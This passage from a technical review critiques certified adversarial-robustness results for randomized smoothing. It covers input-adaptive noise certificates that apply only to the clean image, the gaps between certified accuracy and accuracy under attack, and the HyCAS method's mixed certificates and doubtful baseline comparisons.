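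However, the certificate for the third version assumes that the noise stays fixed when an attacker changes the image. The extra network sets the noise based on the clean image x, but a deployed system receives only x + δ. If it sets the noise based on x + δ, it uses a different smoothed classifier, and the certificate for x doesn't apply to that classifier.

This gap could be very large, because the extra network also chooses an offset to add to the image. In the extreme case, it could recognize a cat and add an offset that makes every noisy copy look like a cat. The vote would be nearly unanimous and the certified radius large, but an attacker would only have to fool the extra network. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure doesn't inject noise into perturbed inputs, and regard the certificate as a statement about the clean image. The 65% is therefore not a guarantee for a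 system that chooses its noise based on the image it receives.

The two versions that don't adapt to each image avoid this problem. Learning one pattern for the whole dataset improved certified accuracy modestly when measured by the largest ball and much more when measured by volume. The fixed pattern even reduced accuracy at given radii on CIFAR-10. The evidence for a larger worst-case guarantee in practice is therefore much weaker than the best figures suggest. Jeong and colleagues also proved that noise levels that vary with the input eventually run into the curse of dimensionality, which is another reason for caution.

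### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

Certified accuracy is usually well below accuracy under attack. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), the gap was as large as 30 percentage points. The certificates used only 200 noisy copies and a σ of 0.25, so even a unanimous vote would prove a radius of no more than 0.46 at 99.9% confidence. The attacks came from a different model, which probably made them weaker. The two figures also have different denominators, because accuracy under attack covers only inputs classified correctly before the attack, while certified accuracy counts errors and abstentions as failures.

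In *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026) try to improve both certified and empirical robustness with one design, HyCAS. It limits the network's Lipschitz constant to 2 and adds random filters and masks inside the layers. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, HyCAS reached 80.7% accuracy at radius 0, 54.8% at radius 0.5 and 36.8% at radius 1. SmoothMix had reached 37.2% at radius 1 five years earlier, so the improvement is at small radii.

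HyCAS computes two certificates for each image and returns the one with the larger radius. One comes from randomized smoothing and applies to the smoothed classifier. The other has a radius equal to the top score's lead divided by four and applies to the network's average output without input noise. These two classifiers may assign different classes to the same image. Choosing the larger radius therefore doesn't certify any single classifier, unless the deployed system specifies how to combine the two and someone proves that the combination is robust.

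Some of Dhar and colleagues' comparisons are also doubtful. For standard smoothing on ImageNet with σ = 0.5, they list 0% certified accuracy at radius 1, but Cohen and colleagues had reported 37%.

HyCAS scored 86.9% on chest X-rays under AutoAttack at a radius of 8/255, compared with 84.5% for the next-best method. The standard deviations were about 2.4 points, so the lead is not clear-cut. Randomness inside a network can also make gradient-based attacks less effective, and Dhar and colleagues note that attacks that average over this randomness have broken many earlier defences.

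For chest X-rays, the certified accuracy was 61.9% at a Euclidean radius of 0.5. Dhar and colleagues attribute gaps between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack to conservative certificates and to the difference between Euclidean balls and boxes. But they also trained the networks differently, using Gaussian noise for certification and adversarial examples for the attack tests. The two accuracies are therefore not lower and upper bounds on the robustness of one network, as they would be if the certificate and the attack had used the same classifier and the same ball.
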